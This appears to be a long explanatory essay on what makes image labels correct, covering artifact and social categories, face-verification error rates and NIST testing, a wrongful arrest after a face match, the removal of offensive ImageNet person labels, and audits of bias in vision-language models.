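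More than 20 years later, Malt and a colleague asked 46 students whether objects such as an odd-looking stool were "really" stools. About half the students learned that the manufacturer had chosen the name. The others learned that somebody had found the object at a garage sale and chosen a name to sell it under on eBay. This made no detectable difference to the ratings, although the manufacturer's choice should have raised them for the odd-looking stool if the maker's intention fixes what a thing is. The ratings followed almost exactly how typical other students had found each object (correlations of 0.98 and 0.96). When a separate group rated whether the objects were "not really" stools, the untypical ones again received middling scores.

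In a second experiment, people over 70 rated a dial telephone 6.75 out of 7 for being "really" a phone and a smartphone 4.31. Students rated them 6.38 and 6.63. The two groups had grown up with different phones, and they are unlikely to have disagreed about what a smartphone does.

A defender of Bloom could reply that the eBay group guessed the maker's intention from how each object looked. An object's history did matter in other experiments by Malt and Steven Sloman. People read, for example, about an object made as a tea kettle that someone else later used as a watering can. They accepted both names in conversation, and usually favoured the original one when asked what the object really was. But their answers also depended on how long the new use had lasted and which use the listener knew better.

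Malt suspects that artifacts only resemble one another to various degrees and that languages name different clusters of them, so there are no fixed artifact kinds to discover. English distinguishes chairs from sofas by how many people they seat, while Chinese distinguishes *yizi* from *safa* by whether they are padded, so a padded armchair is a chair in English but a *safa* in Chinese. Many objects that are bottles in English are not *botellas* in Spanish. ImageNet's makers searched for pictures in Chinese and Spanish, which may have brought in some objects that English speakers would name differently.

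This evidence doesn't rule out artifact kinds, because every experiment of this sort has to ask about them in words. Guengoer (2023) defends the less drastic view that there is more than one legitimate way to group artifacts into kinds. In either case, a labeller can be wrong about who made an object or how people use it, and these facts can still leave two names acceptable.

### Banknotes, brides and police officers

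A banknote is an artifact too, but being money is different from being a piece of printed paper. The philosopher John Searle analysed such facts with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". In the United States (C), for example, a dollar bill that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing has issued (X) is money (Y), because people there collectively accept such bills as money. Thomasson restates the idea as a condition:

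x is money if and only if people collectively accept that anything meeting certain conditions is money, and x meets those conditions

Americans therefore cannot be wrong in thinking that meeting the conditions they accept is enough to make a bill money, because their acceptance makes it enough. Money differs in this way from gold, about which everyone could be wrong.

People can still be wrong about whether a particular bill is money. A perfect forgery may circulate for years without anybody doubting it, but it isn't money because it doesn't meet the accepted condition of coming from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing. A genuine bill that slips behind the printing press is money even if nobody ever sees it again.

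Acceptance can also end, as when the Indian government announced in November 2016 that its 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. Photographs of one of these notes taken at 11 p.m. that night and at 1 a.m. could have been identical, but the label "legal tender" would have been correct only for the earlier one.

A general rule covers all dollar bills, but people have to accept each marriage individually. A photograph of a woman in a long white dress may show a bride, an actress or a model for a dress shop. A bride in red, as is common in India, may not look like a bride to a labeller who knows only white weddings. A police uniform is evidence that its wearer is a police officer, but an actor or an impostor can wear one, and a detective may wear jeans.

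Thomasson emphasises that only the group whose acceptance creates a category has this protection from error. Outsiders can be entirely wrong about another society's money or marriages, and have to learn about them much as they would about snakes. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that their European annotators may have missed cultural nuances in classes such as "abaya", a loose robe that many Muslim women wear.

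### People who react to a label

The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people, unlike snakes, can change in response to a classification. His examples came largely from psychiatry, where a diagnosis affects how patients understand and describe themselves, and doctors then revise the diagnosis to fit the patients. He called this a looping effect.

Such an effect may appear in photographs as a change of clothes. In the 1980s, some English football hooligans swapped their club colours for expensive sportswear, partly so that they would not match the police's idea of what a hooligan looked like. A classifier trained on earlier pictures would have missed them and still labelled peaceful fans in scarves as hooligans.

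Dogs make the contrast with nature less sharp, because a classification can change animals too. Breeders choose which dogs to mate partly by a written standard for the breed. But the dogs don't know about the standard, so whoever labels the breed doesn't have to worry that the dogs will try to evade it.

Sally Haslanger's work raises a different difficulty for the idea that people can't be wrong about their own social categories. Haslanger distinguishes the concept people think they are applying from the one that guides their practice. In one of Haslanger's examples, a school's official rule may be that pupils who arrive after a certain time are late, while teachers mark as late only those who arrive after attendance is taken. If a camera with a clock at the school door applied the official rule perfectly, its labels could still differ from the register.

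Haslanger writes mainly about gender and race, and holds that they depend on how a society ranks and treats people, though many people take them to be natural divisions. Such a category can be real, in that it affects people's lives, even if most people who use it are wrong about what it is.

This is compatible with Thomasson's argument, which rules out error only about the conditions that a group accepts as sufficient. The members of a society may all believe that God appointed their king, when their own acceptance made him king. Some social facts don't depend on acceptance. For example, a group can be bigoted without anybody believing that it is, so its members' answers would be poor evidence of whether the group is bigoted.

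### What a labeller can find out

A labeller therefore needs different help for different classes.

| Category | Whom or what to ask | What a photograph may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Species of snake | An expert, the place where someone took the picture, or a DNA test | Ancestry, if two species look alike |
| Chair or key | The maker, the users, or whoever needs the label | What the maker intended and how people use it |
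| Banknote, bride or police officer | The rules that a community accepts, and a record showing that the case meets them | Where the note came from, what happened at the ceremony, or whether the officer still has the job |

One photograph is often enough in practice to label something correctly. Nothing else looks much like a giraffe, and if Malt is right that people name things largely by resemblance, an ordinary chair's appearance is a large part of what makes its label correct. No photograph, however sharp, is enough when two things look identical but have different labels because of something outside the scene, as with the rupee notes before and after midnight.

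Some categories that depend on rules don't have this problem. "Checkmate" exists only because chess players accept certain rules, but a photograph of the board is nearly always enough to identify it. An exception is the rare position in which a player can escape only by an *en passant* capture, which is legal only if the opponent has just moved a pawn two squares. Checkmate depends almost entirely on the arrangement of the pieces, whereas marriage and money depend on events that happened elsewhere.

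### Are all these categories conventions?

One could argue that all labels are equally conventional. Astronomers voted on the definition of "planet", biologists choose between definitions of a species, and English speakers stopped distinguishing laptops from notebooks. The opposite view is that only social kinds are conventional, because snakes would still be snakes and chairs would still be chairs whatever people accepted.

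We can test the two views by supposing that everyone changes their mind. If everyone came to believe that the snake in the photograph was a horned viper, they would all be wrong, but if everyone in a country stopped accepting its banknotes, the notes would no longer be money there. Smartphones seem to fall in between. A change of opinion can't alter what their makers intended, but it may well be what made smartphones "really" phones.

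If people started using the word "sidewinder" for horned vipers, the old ImageNet label would still have been wrong in the sense originally intended. Convention determines which animals the word refers to, but not whether this snake is one of them. With money, convention determines both what the word means and which pieces of paper count as money.

Natural, artifact and social categories don't seem equally conventional. But even natural categories can depend partly on convention, since there are sometimes several natural groupings and people have to pick one, as with Pluto and the elephants. These examples don't settle whether anything independent of what people accept makes an act cruel, as moral realists believe.

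Even when a label depends entirely on convention, the labeller usually can't change that convention. An annotator in Prague who labels a photograph of a wedding in Jaipur has to find out whether the people at the ceremony accepted the woman in red as a bride, because labelling her can't make her one or stop her being one.

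## Face verification, where a hidden fact settles the answer

In face verification, a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. It automates the task of an airport officer who compares a traveller with a passport photograph. The photograph either shows the traveller or it doesn't, and the officer's opinion can't change that. Unlike a marriage, this fact doesn't depend on what any community accepts.

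### From two photographs to one answer

In *Face Recognition*, a talk on the state of the technology, Grother (2026) describes how a program compares two photographs of faces. The program finds the face in each photograph and aligns it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network then turns each face into a vector. Training has adjusted the network so that two photographs of the same person usually give similar vectors. The program computes a similarity score from the two vectors and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. It has no list of classes, so it can compare photographs of people who were not in its training data.

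Suppose the vectors have only three numbers (real ones typically have hundreds). The passport photograph gives (2, 1, 2) and the photograph taken at the gate gives (1, 2, 2). Both vectors have length 3, so the cosine similarity is

(2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2) / (3 × 3) = 8/9 = 0.89

With a threshold of 0.8 the program reports a match, and with a threshold of 0.9 it doesn't.

Two error rates describe how well a program works at a given threshold:

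false match rate (FMR) = share of pairs of different people that score at or above the threshold

false non-match rate (FNMR) = share of pairs of the same person that score below the threshold

Suppose a test uses a million pairs of different people and 10,000 pairs of the same person. At a threshold of 0.8, the system wrongly matches 10 of the different-person pairs and wrongly rejects 50 of the same-person pairs, so the FMR is 1 in 100,000 and the FNMR is 0.5%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 might leave only one false match but produce 200 false non-matches, for an FMR of 1 in a million and an FNMR of 2%.

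### One face against a million

A program can also search for an unknown person by comparing one photograph with every face in a database. Suppose the person is not among the million people in the database, and the FMR is 1 in 100,000. The expected number of false matches is 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N = 1 − 0.99999^1,000,000 = 0.99995

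where N is the number of faces in the database. An error rate that seems negligible for one comparison makes a false match almost certain in the search.

Even a small database can produce false matches if the program runs many searches. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against photographs of 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of 1 in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching a cheat, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms.

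The usual remedy is a higher threshold. To reduce the chance of a false match to 1 in 1,000 in a search of a million faces, the FMR has to be about 1 in a billion, and the program will then miss more of the people it should find. The formula is approximate, and Grother notes that some algorithms produce false matches at a roughly constant rate regardless of database size.

Police investigators often use no threshold. The program returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight highest-scoring faces, and a person reviews them. If the suspect isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong. A classifier that has to choose from a fixed list of classes has the same limitation.

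### What the threshold does not change

A group can settle who counts as tall by agreeing on a cut-off, but a face verification threshold doesn't settle who the traveller is. Moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 changes only the program's answer. Different algorithms can also give different answers about photographs of the same person. Grother shows two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, that two algorithms from 2014 failed to match and two from 2024 and 2025 matched strongly.

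The photographs show the same person if the traveller at the gate is the one who sat for the passport photograph. The officer, the program and even the traveller's relatives could all be wrong about this. Investigators can check the answer using a fingerprint or another document. This evidence can mislead too, since people forge documents, but if the evidence conflicts, investigators can try to find out which part is wrong.

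A higher threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more honest travellers. With the invented error rates above, a gate that handles 10,000 honest travellers a day would wrongly reject 50 of them at the lower threshold and 200 at the higher one. The higher threshold therefore adds 150 manual checks a day, but it cuts the chance that a traveller can use a random stranger's passport from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. The real benefit is harder to estimate because an impostor will probably choose the passport of someone who looks similar.

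Weighing the consequences helped to decide whether a toy should count as a weapon at the school gate, but at the airport it only helps to decide what to do while the answer is uncertain.

### What NIST has measured

Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit, using photographs the developers have never seen. NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers identity. Its Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers other questions about a picture, such as its quality or whether someone has blended two faces.

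The best programs make very few mistakes on good photographs. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:1 Verification*, a developer's summary of NIST's results, reports that the lowest FNMR on visa photographs in March 2023 was 0.06% at an FMR of 1 in a million. Border photographs are harder. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, in a 2026 update, the algorithm in 112th place had an FNMR of 1.08% on them at the same FMR.

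Searches have improved too. One of NEC's algorithms missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in NIST's search of 12 million people and had cut its errors in matching visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

To test the limits of ten face recognition algorithms, Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and searched for it using other photographs of himself. Photographs taken in shadow, from a steep angle and even in full profile returned the portrait in first place with a high score. A few were too difficult, including one for which the portrait was not among the top 50 candidates.

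A poor photograph usually lowers the score, but an extremely small image can score highly against a different person. Grother shows this with a face of 32 by 24 pixels and recommends keeping such images out of the system.

**Ageing.** People first photographed as young teenagers are the hardest to recognise after a long gap. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, searching 1.6 million faces, missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males in this group when the new photograph was taken ten years after the old one. It was most accurate for people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60. Some other algorithms did much better with teenagers.

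A young face can change a great deal in ten years. Although the change is gradual, whether two photos show the same person still has a definite answer. The adult is the same person as the teenager, however little the two faces have in common.

False matches are much more common among some groups than others. Grother reports that one algorithm, at a fixed threshold, matched two different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and two born in Ghana about once in 1,550. All the men were aged 20 to 35. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that the differences depend at least partly on how developers train their algorithms.

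The make-up of a database matters as well. In an example from Grother, a database holds 20,000 people from one group, with an FMR of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, with an FMR of 1 in 10 million. Nobody matches anyone from the other group. A thousand searches for people from each group who aren't in the database give

1,000 × 20,000 × 0.00001 = 200 false matches for the smaller group

1,000 × 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 8 false matches for the larger group

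The smaller group makes up only a fifth of the database but has 25 times as many false matches. An organisation that sets one threshold for everybody may therefore expose some people to much more risk than others.

### Twins and blended portraits

Grother lists twins among the causes of high scores for pairs of different people, and says that about 0.7% of Americans are identical twins. Apple gives a false match rate of about 1 in a million for Face ID, its system for unlocking phones, but warns that false matches are more likely for twins and similar-looking siblings.

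A photograph of a twin shows one twin and not the other, even if nobody can tell which from the picture. Sometimes the picture has enough detail to tell the twins apart, but the program misses it. Grother thinks people may do better than programs on twins if the photographs are good enough, and that people can sometimes rule out a match by finding a small feature in only one of the two photographs.

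Comparing irises can also help tell identical twins apart. In *Analysis of Iris Images from Twins Day*, Matey, Grother and Quinn (2020) found, as expected, that identical twins' irises matched no better than those of unrelated people. Even a person's own left and right irises, which are genetically identical, match no better than two strangers' do.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's guidance on blended portraits, describes pictures that combine two people's faces and resemble both. If a passport carries such a picture, both people may be able to use it. To an officer who knows neither of them, it looks like an ordinary photograph of one person.

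Even if investigators identify both people and recover the original photographs, they can't give a single name in answer to "Whose face is this?" They could say it is both people's face or nobody's, but no further fact about either person would show which is right. This seems to be a case of vagueness, because the contribution of each face can vary by degrees. A portrait with a barely detectable trace of a second person is still a portrait of the first, and nothing marks the point where it stops being one as that trace grows.

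The officer can instead ask whether the passport office issued the passport to this traveller. That question has a definite answer, and Ngan and Grother suggest checking the traveller's fingerprints or irises if the passport stores them. They mainly recommend preventing the problem by having a trusted person or machine take the photograph. They also suggest investigating match scores that fall between the usual ranges for the same person and for different people, though ageing or a poor photograph can produce such scores too.

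Whether a picture is a blend is usually also a hidden fact, and programs can look for evidence of it. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that one leading detector, which compares the suspect picture with a live photograph, would catch about 72% of blends while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine pictures. Nobody knows how common blends are, but if 100 of every 100,000 travellers carried one, the detector would catch 72 of them and flag 999 honest travellers, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. Ngan and Grother therefore advise organisations to set the detector's threshold by weighing the risk of fraud against the number of cases their staff can investigate.

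### What counts as a face?

A program has to find two faces before it can compare them, and this step also has borderline cases. A statue's head, a rubber mask and a car whose headlights look like eyes all resemble faces to some degree. *Seeing Faces in Things* (Freeman, 2024) presents 5,000 web images in which people marked face-like patterns, and finds that a leading detector of human faces responds to them very differently than people do. Part of the reason may be that humans evolved to notice animal faces as well as human ones.

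It isn't clear that the detector is making a mistake when it ignores a coffee stain that looks like a face. People who see a face in the stain don't believe it really has one. Ignoring the stain is a mistake if the detector is meant to predict what people will see, but not if it is meant to find people. No record of the stain's history could settle which purpose the detector should have.

Such cases have affected NIST's own tests. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, mention test images in which the face was a tattoo, a print on a T-shirt or a photograph on a wall. A photograph on a wall may well show a real person's face, but not that of the person the police were photographing. As with the stone lion, whether it should count depends on the purpose of the search.

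### Wrong records and a wrongful arrest

The identity labels in these tests come from records, which can be wrong. Grother explains that some apparent false matches among 12 million police photographs are correct, because the records list one person under two identities. The test still counts these matches as errors. Records can also put photographs of two people under one identity, which makes a program that tells them apart seem to miss a match. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports substantially lower false non-match rates on a set of police photographs with better identity labels.

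Correcting an identity label requires only better evidence about who was in front of the camera, whereas ImageNet's "canoe" labels could not be corrected until somebody had decided what the class should mean.

A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest when police treat it as proof. Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In November 2026 a federal judge allowed Osorio's lawsuit against a detective to continue, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The court has not yet decided whether the detective is liable. CBS News' *Florida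 man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

Osorio was somewhere else, however closely he resembled the person at the bank and however many people thought the faces matched. A second opinion on the photographs might not have prevented the arrest. A search picks out the most similar faces in a database, so even a wrong candidate is likely to look right to a reviewer. People are also far worse than programs at comparing strangers' faces, according to Grother. Evidence of where Osorio had been was more useful because it didn't depend on his appearance.

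### Is face recognition a good model for other concepts?

Face verification shows that a network can learn a distinction that nobody knows how to write down as a rule. The same is probably true of "cat" and "chair", and it is one reason people bring up faces when they argue about whether AI could learn human values.

What makes an answer correct in face verification is less likely to carry over to other recognition tasks. Evidence about a person's history can show that every labeller was wrong about a pair of photographs. The same is true of evidence about a snake's species or a banknote's origin. But no evidence about a striped cat will show whether "tabby cat" or "tiger cat" is the right label, and a record of what someone felt would not fully settle whether their face looks contemptuous.

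The comparison is also slightly unfair, because "the same person" is a relation between particular people, while "cat" is a category with many members. The closest equivalent of "cat" in a face recognition system is "face", which does have borderline cases, such as masks and statues. A program can therefore be extremely accurate at telling people apart even if its designers haven't decided whether those count as faces.

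Even the question of whether someone is the same person may have a clear answer only because of how human lives normally go. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons dividing a patient's brain and putting each half into a different body. Both people who wake up remember the patient's life. If they presented the patient's passport at an airport, the officer could know everything about the operation and still not know whose passport it was.

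## Offensive and value-laden labels for people

Face matching systems only identify people, but some other systems classify what people are like. For about ten years, the full ImageNet collection included labels for this purpose, such as "debtor", "snob" and "failure".

### How ImageNet came to classify people

ImageNet-1k has only three classes of person: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But it is a small part of the full ImageNet collection, which has 21,841 synsets, of which 2,832 were kinds of person, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019). Several of ImageNet's original creators worked on that study.

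ImageNet's makers wanted pictures for as many English nouns as possible, so they took their list from WordNet. A dictionary has good reason to include insults, since people use them. In 2009 the makers dropped every synset (set of synonyms) whose definition contained a warning such as "derogatory" or "slur", but WordNet had not marked all its offensive words this way.

ImageNet also included labels for things that a photograph cannot show. A search engine returns pictures for almost any noun, and ImageNet's yes-or-no question encouraged workers to accept these pictures. For example, most of the pictures for "Bahamian" showed people in a traditional costume that Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines favour such distinctive pictures, and annotators agree about them most easily.

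### Two critiques from outside

In September 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew wide attention to these labels. Their *Excavating AI* describes a child in sunglasses labelled "failure", a sleeping airline passenger labelled "snob" and a young woman on a beach towel labelled "kleptomaniac". ImageNet even had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although a person's academic rank isn't visible in their face.

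They also trained a classifier on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Visitors uploaded a photograph, and the program drew a box around each face and added a label, often an insult. In *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen calls the project "a provocation". The artists took it offline after 27 September 2019, saying it had made its point, as The Art Newspaper (2019) reported.

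ImageNet Roulette showed what happens when a program applies the labels to real people. It is weaker evidence about the systems in use at the time, because most of them relied on models trained on ImageNet-1k (WIRED, 2019).

*Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) found that other datasets had inherited the same vocabulary. Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million small pictures, had slurs among its WordNet labels, and its makers withdrew it after press coverage of the paper. CIFAR-10 comes from Tiny Images, but none of its ten classes is a kind of person. Tencent ML-Images still contained at least 315 categories that the ImageNet team had rejected, including "bad person", "orphan" and "mamma's boy".

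Prabhu and Birhane objected to some of the pictures as well as the labels, and an accurate label such as "bikini" would not resolve their objection to a picture. Programs detected faces in 83,436 images of ImageNet-1k, mostly in classes that are not about people. The researchers confirmed by hand that 62 images were misogynistic, including pornography and pictures of women on beaches taken without their consent.

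### How the ImageNet team filtered the labels

Yang and colleagues first had twelve graduate students from four countries mark each of the 2,832 synsets as offensive, sensitive or safe. Offensive labels, such as slurs and profanity, insult people in any context. Sensitive labels may hurt people if applied wrongly, and the instructions gave "Russian", "Christian", "woman" and "thief" as examples. The students were to choose the stricter mark when in doubt and to ignore whether a photograph could show the trait.

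They judged 1,593 synsets unsafe. The Art Newspaper gives the split as 438 offensive and 1,155 sensitive.

For the other 1,239, the team measured imageability, which is how easily a word calls up a mental picture. Online workers rated each synset from 1 ("very hard") to 5 ("very easy"). They also rated some words with an obvious answer, such as "skier" (5) and "agnostic" (1), and the team discarded all the ratings of any worker whose error on these was 2 or more:

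error = square root of the average of (rating − expected rating)²

A worker who gave "skier" a 4 and "agnostic" a 3 would have an error of √((1 + 4)/2) = 1.58, which is acceptable.

The team stopped collecting ratings for a word once the latest three all lay within one standard deviation of the mean of the earlier ones. For example, if the first two ratings are 4 and 5, their mean is 4.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5. If the next three are 4, 5 and 4, collection stops, and the word's score is the mean of all five ratings, 22/5 = 4.4. The team recommended training models only on words that scored at least 4.

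| Person categories | Synsets | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Safe | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Safe, with imageability of 4 or more | 158 | 133,697 |

Only 5.6% of the synsets passed both filters. "Rock star" (4.86) and "cashier" (4.20) passed, while "bookworm" (3.77), "job candidate" (2.64) and "hobbyist" (1.20) did not.

Imageability is an imperfect measure of what a photograph can show. "Daughter" scored 5.0, though nothing in a picture of a woman marks her as a daughter. Yang and colleagues suggest that workers who had daughters thought of them. Unfamiliar words scored low. "Cotter", a word for a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

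High accuracy also doesn't show that a classifier has learned to recognise a kind of person. The team trained a network on 143 of the safe categories, and its accuracy was 63.8% on the easily pictured ones and 53.0% on the rest. It reached 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed old artifacts.

### Which labels are still in circulation

The ImageNet team disabled downloads of the full collection in January 2019. In March 2021, it announced that it had removed 2,702 person synsets from the full download (ImageNet, 2021). That is 28 more than the paper's figures give (2,832 − 158 = 2,674), and the announcement does not explain the difference. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, including its three person classes, stayed the same.

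Removing data from one website does not affect earlier copies or the models trained on them. Crawford and Paglen also warn that deleting a dataset makes it harder to trace where a model's faults came from. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021) describes a processed version of the full collection that still had "person" among its broadest classes, though that alone does not show which narrower labels it kept.

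Newer models mostly learn from captions instead of WordNet labels. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) connects criticism of ImageNet's labels to criticism of alt-text, the descriptions that websites attach to their pictures. These datasets have no predefined list of person categories to filter, so any word that people write beside a photograph can become a label.

### Three faults that better annotation does not repair

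A label can insult the person in the picture. A slur does so even when the annotator is certain that the person belongs to the group it refers to. More careful annotation wouldn't fix this, but replacing the slur with a neutral word in the label vocabulary would help.

A label can also name something a photograph doesn't show, such as whether someone is a debtor, which a bank statement could establish. Even if annotators used everyone's bank statements to label every training picture correctly, the model would still receive each new photograph without a bank statement. It could learn only which clothes or surroundings tended to accompany debt in the training pictures. The snake from Utah was also hard to identify, but a sidewinder's ancestry at least affects how it looks.

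Labelling someone a "failure" also judges their worth. Even after reading a full biography of the child in sunglasses, or of an adult, an annotator would have to decide what makes a life successful. People who saw the label would take it as a verdict on the person even if the dataset's makers defined it as "someone whose business closed within a year", which annotators could apply consistently. Renaming the category "former business owner" would remove the verdict, but, as with "debtor", annotators couldn't see from an image whether the label applied.

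Even strong agreement between annotators is poor evidence that a label such as "loser" fits the person in a photograph. If ten out of ten workers called a man a loser, this would mainly show what they think of people who look like him.

The team's filters do not separate these faults cleanly. The sensitive group includes "thief" and "underling", which the instructions describe as labels you would not like for yourself, but also "Anglo-Saxon" and "theist", which are not value judgments. Prabhu and Birhane at one point call the 1,593 rejected categories "non-imageable", though the students had rejected them as offensive or sensitive.

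Some sensitive labels are easy to picture. In an earlier post, Yang and colleagues reported that 219 of the 2,394 safe or sensitive synsets scored above 4 for imageability, which suggests that about 60 of the sensitive ones did. People who easily picture a nationality or a religion may just be picturing a stereotype.

### Divers, brides and the values in a filter

None of this justifies banning every label for people. The ImageNet team gives the example of a program that recognises swimmers, which could alert a lifeguard. Few people would object to the label "scuba diver", and someone searching their own wedding photographs for the bride will probably want the program to find her.

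These labels work best as descriptions of what is happening in the picture. A person underwater in a wetsuit and mask is diving, whatever their job is. "Beekeeper" is harder to treat this way because the category mostly shows people with bees, but a beekeeper on a train is still a beekeeper. Yang and colleagues ask whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball", which is clumsy but can be supported by a photograph. They also ask whether "bridegroom" depends too much on cultural assumptions, and the same doubt applies to "bride".

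Crawford and Paglen object that removing offensive terms can't make a dataset neutral, because somebody has to decide which categories and pictures belong in it. The filters support this objection, since twelve students at one university decided what might offend, and a cut-off of 3.7 instead of 4 would have restored the label "bookworm". The team itself calls offensiveness subjective and changeable, and has invited the public to report more labels.

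The objection seems correct, but it doesn't justify leaving the slurs in, since that would also be a decision about values. It gives people who filter a dataset a reason to publish their criteria, as this team did. Removing "bad person" is easy to defend because hardly anyone needs a program that recognises one, but people could reasonably disagree about removing "nurse" or "orphan".

### Gender, sexuality and character

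Some researchers deliberately build systems to infer personal traits. UTKFace, a dataset of over 20,000 faces, labels each face with an age, one of five races, and a gender of 0 (male) or 1 (female). Crawford and Paglen object to the binary choice and to the assumption that a photograph reveals a person's gender identity.

Yang and colleagues asked workers about *perceived* gender, which depends on the viewer as well as the person shown. They used the answers to measure the dataset's balance, but did not publish them for individual pictures because a wrong label could distress the person shown. Prabhu and Birhane call classifying gender from appearance scientifically flawed, yet used such classifiers for their census of ImageNet. This is awkward, but it is hard to count who appears in a dataset without them.

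In the best-known study of a trait that faces supposedly reveal, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported in 2018 that a neural network detected sexual orientation from photographs better than people did. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, the network picked out the gay man 81% of the time.

*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) summarises the main criticism of programs that predict sexual orientation from faces, which is that they often detect how people present themselves in a particular culture rather than a biological sign. Possible examples are hairstyle and the choice of background in a profile picture. If so, a program may fail on people who present themselves differently, and its success doesn't show that faces reveal orientation.

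Even a fairly accurate program for guessing sexual orientation from faces would mislabel many people. Suppose it classified 80% of gay men and 80% of straight men correctly, and 50 men in a group of 1,000 were gay. It would label 40 gay men and 190 straight men "gay", so only about 17% of those labels would be right. In countries that punish homosexuality, being labeled "gay" could be dangerous whether or not the label was right.

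People usually know their own sexual orientation, but the label "criminal" is less clear. A conviction is on record, whereas a criminal tendency is partly a prediction and partly a judgment of someone's character. Datta and colleagues mention a since-retracted 2020 paper on detecting criminal tendency from faces.

### Audits of captions and current models

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examined the captions in a dataset of about 400 million pictures from the web. Programs found about 200 million people in the pictures and labelled their perceived gender and race. The team selected the captions that contained any of 63 words related to crime. People perceived as men appeared with these captions 57% more often than expected from their share of the dataset, people perceived as Black 51% more often, and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206%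 more often.

A caption about a murder may belong to a picture of a detective or a victim, so these figures are not counts of people labeled as criminals. But a model learns from the association either way. The gender balance of the pictures captioned with a word predicted 60–70% of the variation in gender bias among models trained on this or similar data. The results for race were inconclusive.

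Two people who labelled perceived race in a sample of 648 images had an agreement of 0.654 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.654 means that people agreed with each other on about 70% of the images, if chance alone would produce agreement on one in eight. The program agreed with people almost as well (0.638), so it reproduced perceived race about as reliably as a second person would. Neither result shows how the people in the pictures would describe themselves.

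Current models often refuse to guess such traits. Datta and colleagues showed AI-generated faces to a Gemini model and a GPT model and asked whether each person was gay or straight, and both consistently refused. But when asked to make a face look gay or straight, Gemini almost always complied and GPT complied about 76% of the time. Both also complied with more than 97% of requests to depict a person with or without a criminal record.

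A separate classifier could tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones 83–88% of the time. Any model that followed the request would produce some difference, and drawing a stereotype on request does not show that a model would otherwise apply it. But the stereotype carried over when the models wrote character sketches from the altered pictures without being given the original request. They gave the "gay" characters jobs in fashion and theatre more often.

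Other audits require the model to answer. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) had five models choose occupations for people in photographs "despite the limited context". The options included "criminal" and "homemaker". The models' stated reasons included smiling as evidence for both engineer and homemaker. In *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025), four of five models were no more likely than average to attribute any negative personality trait to women, while men got above-average scores on more than 60% of those traits.

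*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edited only the face in a photograph and asked a model which version seemed richer, better educated or more comfortable to approach. The prompt told the model to imitate how people might judge by appearance, even if the judgement was a stereotype, so a biased answer could be an accurate report of a common prejudice. These tests show which associations a model has learned, but not how often it would express them unprompted.

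### What EU law prohibits

*Article 5* of the European Union's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as a face, to infer a person's race, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. It also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

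The law allows some sorting of pictures, since *Recital 30* exempts the lawful labelling of lawfully acquired biometric data, for example by hair or eye colour. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines permit detecting a smile but treat concluding that the person is happy as emotion recognition. This is close to the distinction between visible and invisible traits. The ban on emotion recognition also depends on the setting. CMS's *EU Commission issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that it doesn't cover customers. The ban therefore stops a supermarket from monitoring the moods of its cashiers but not those of its shoppers.

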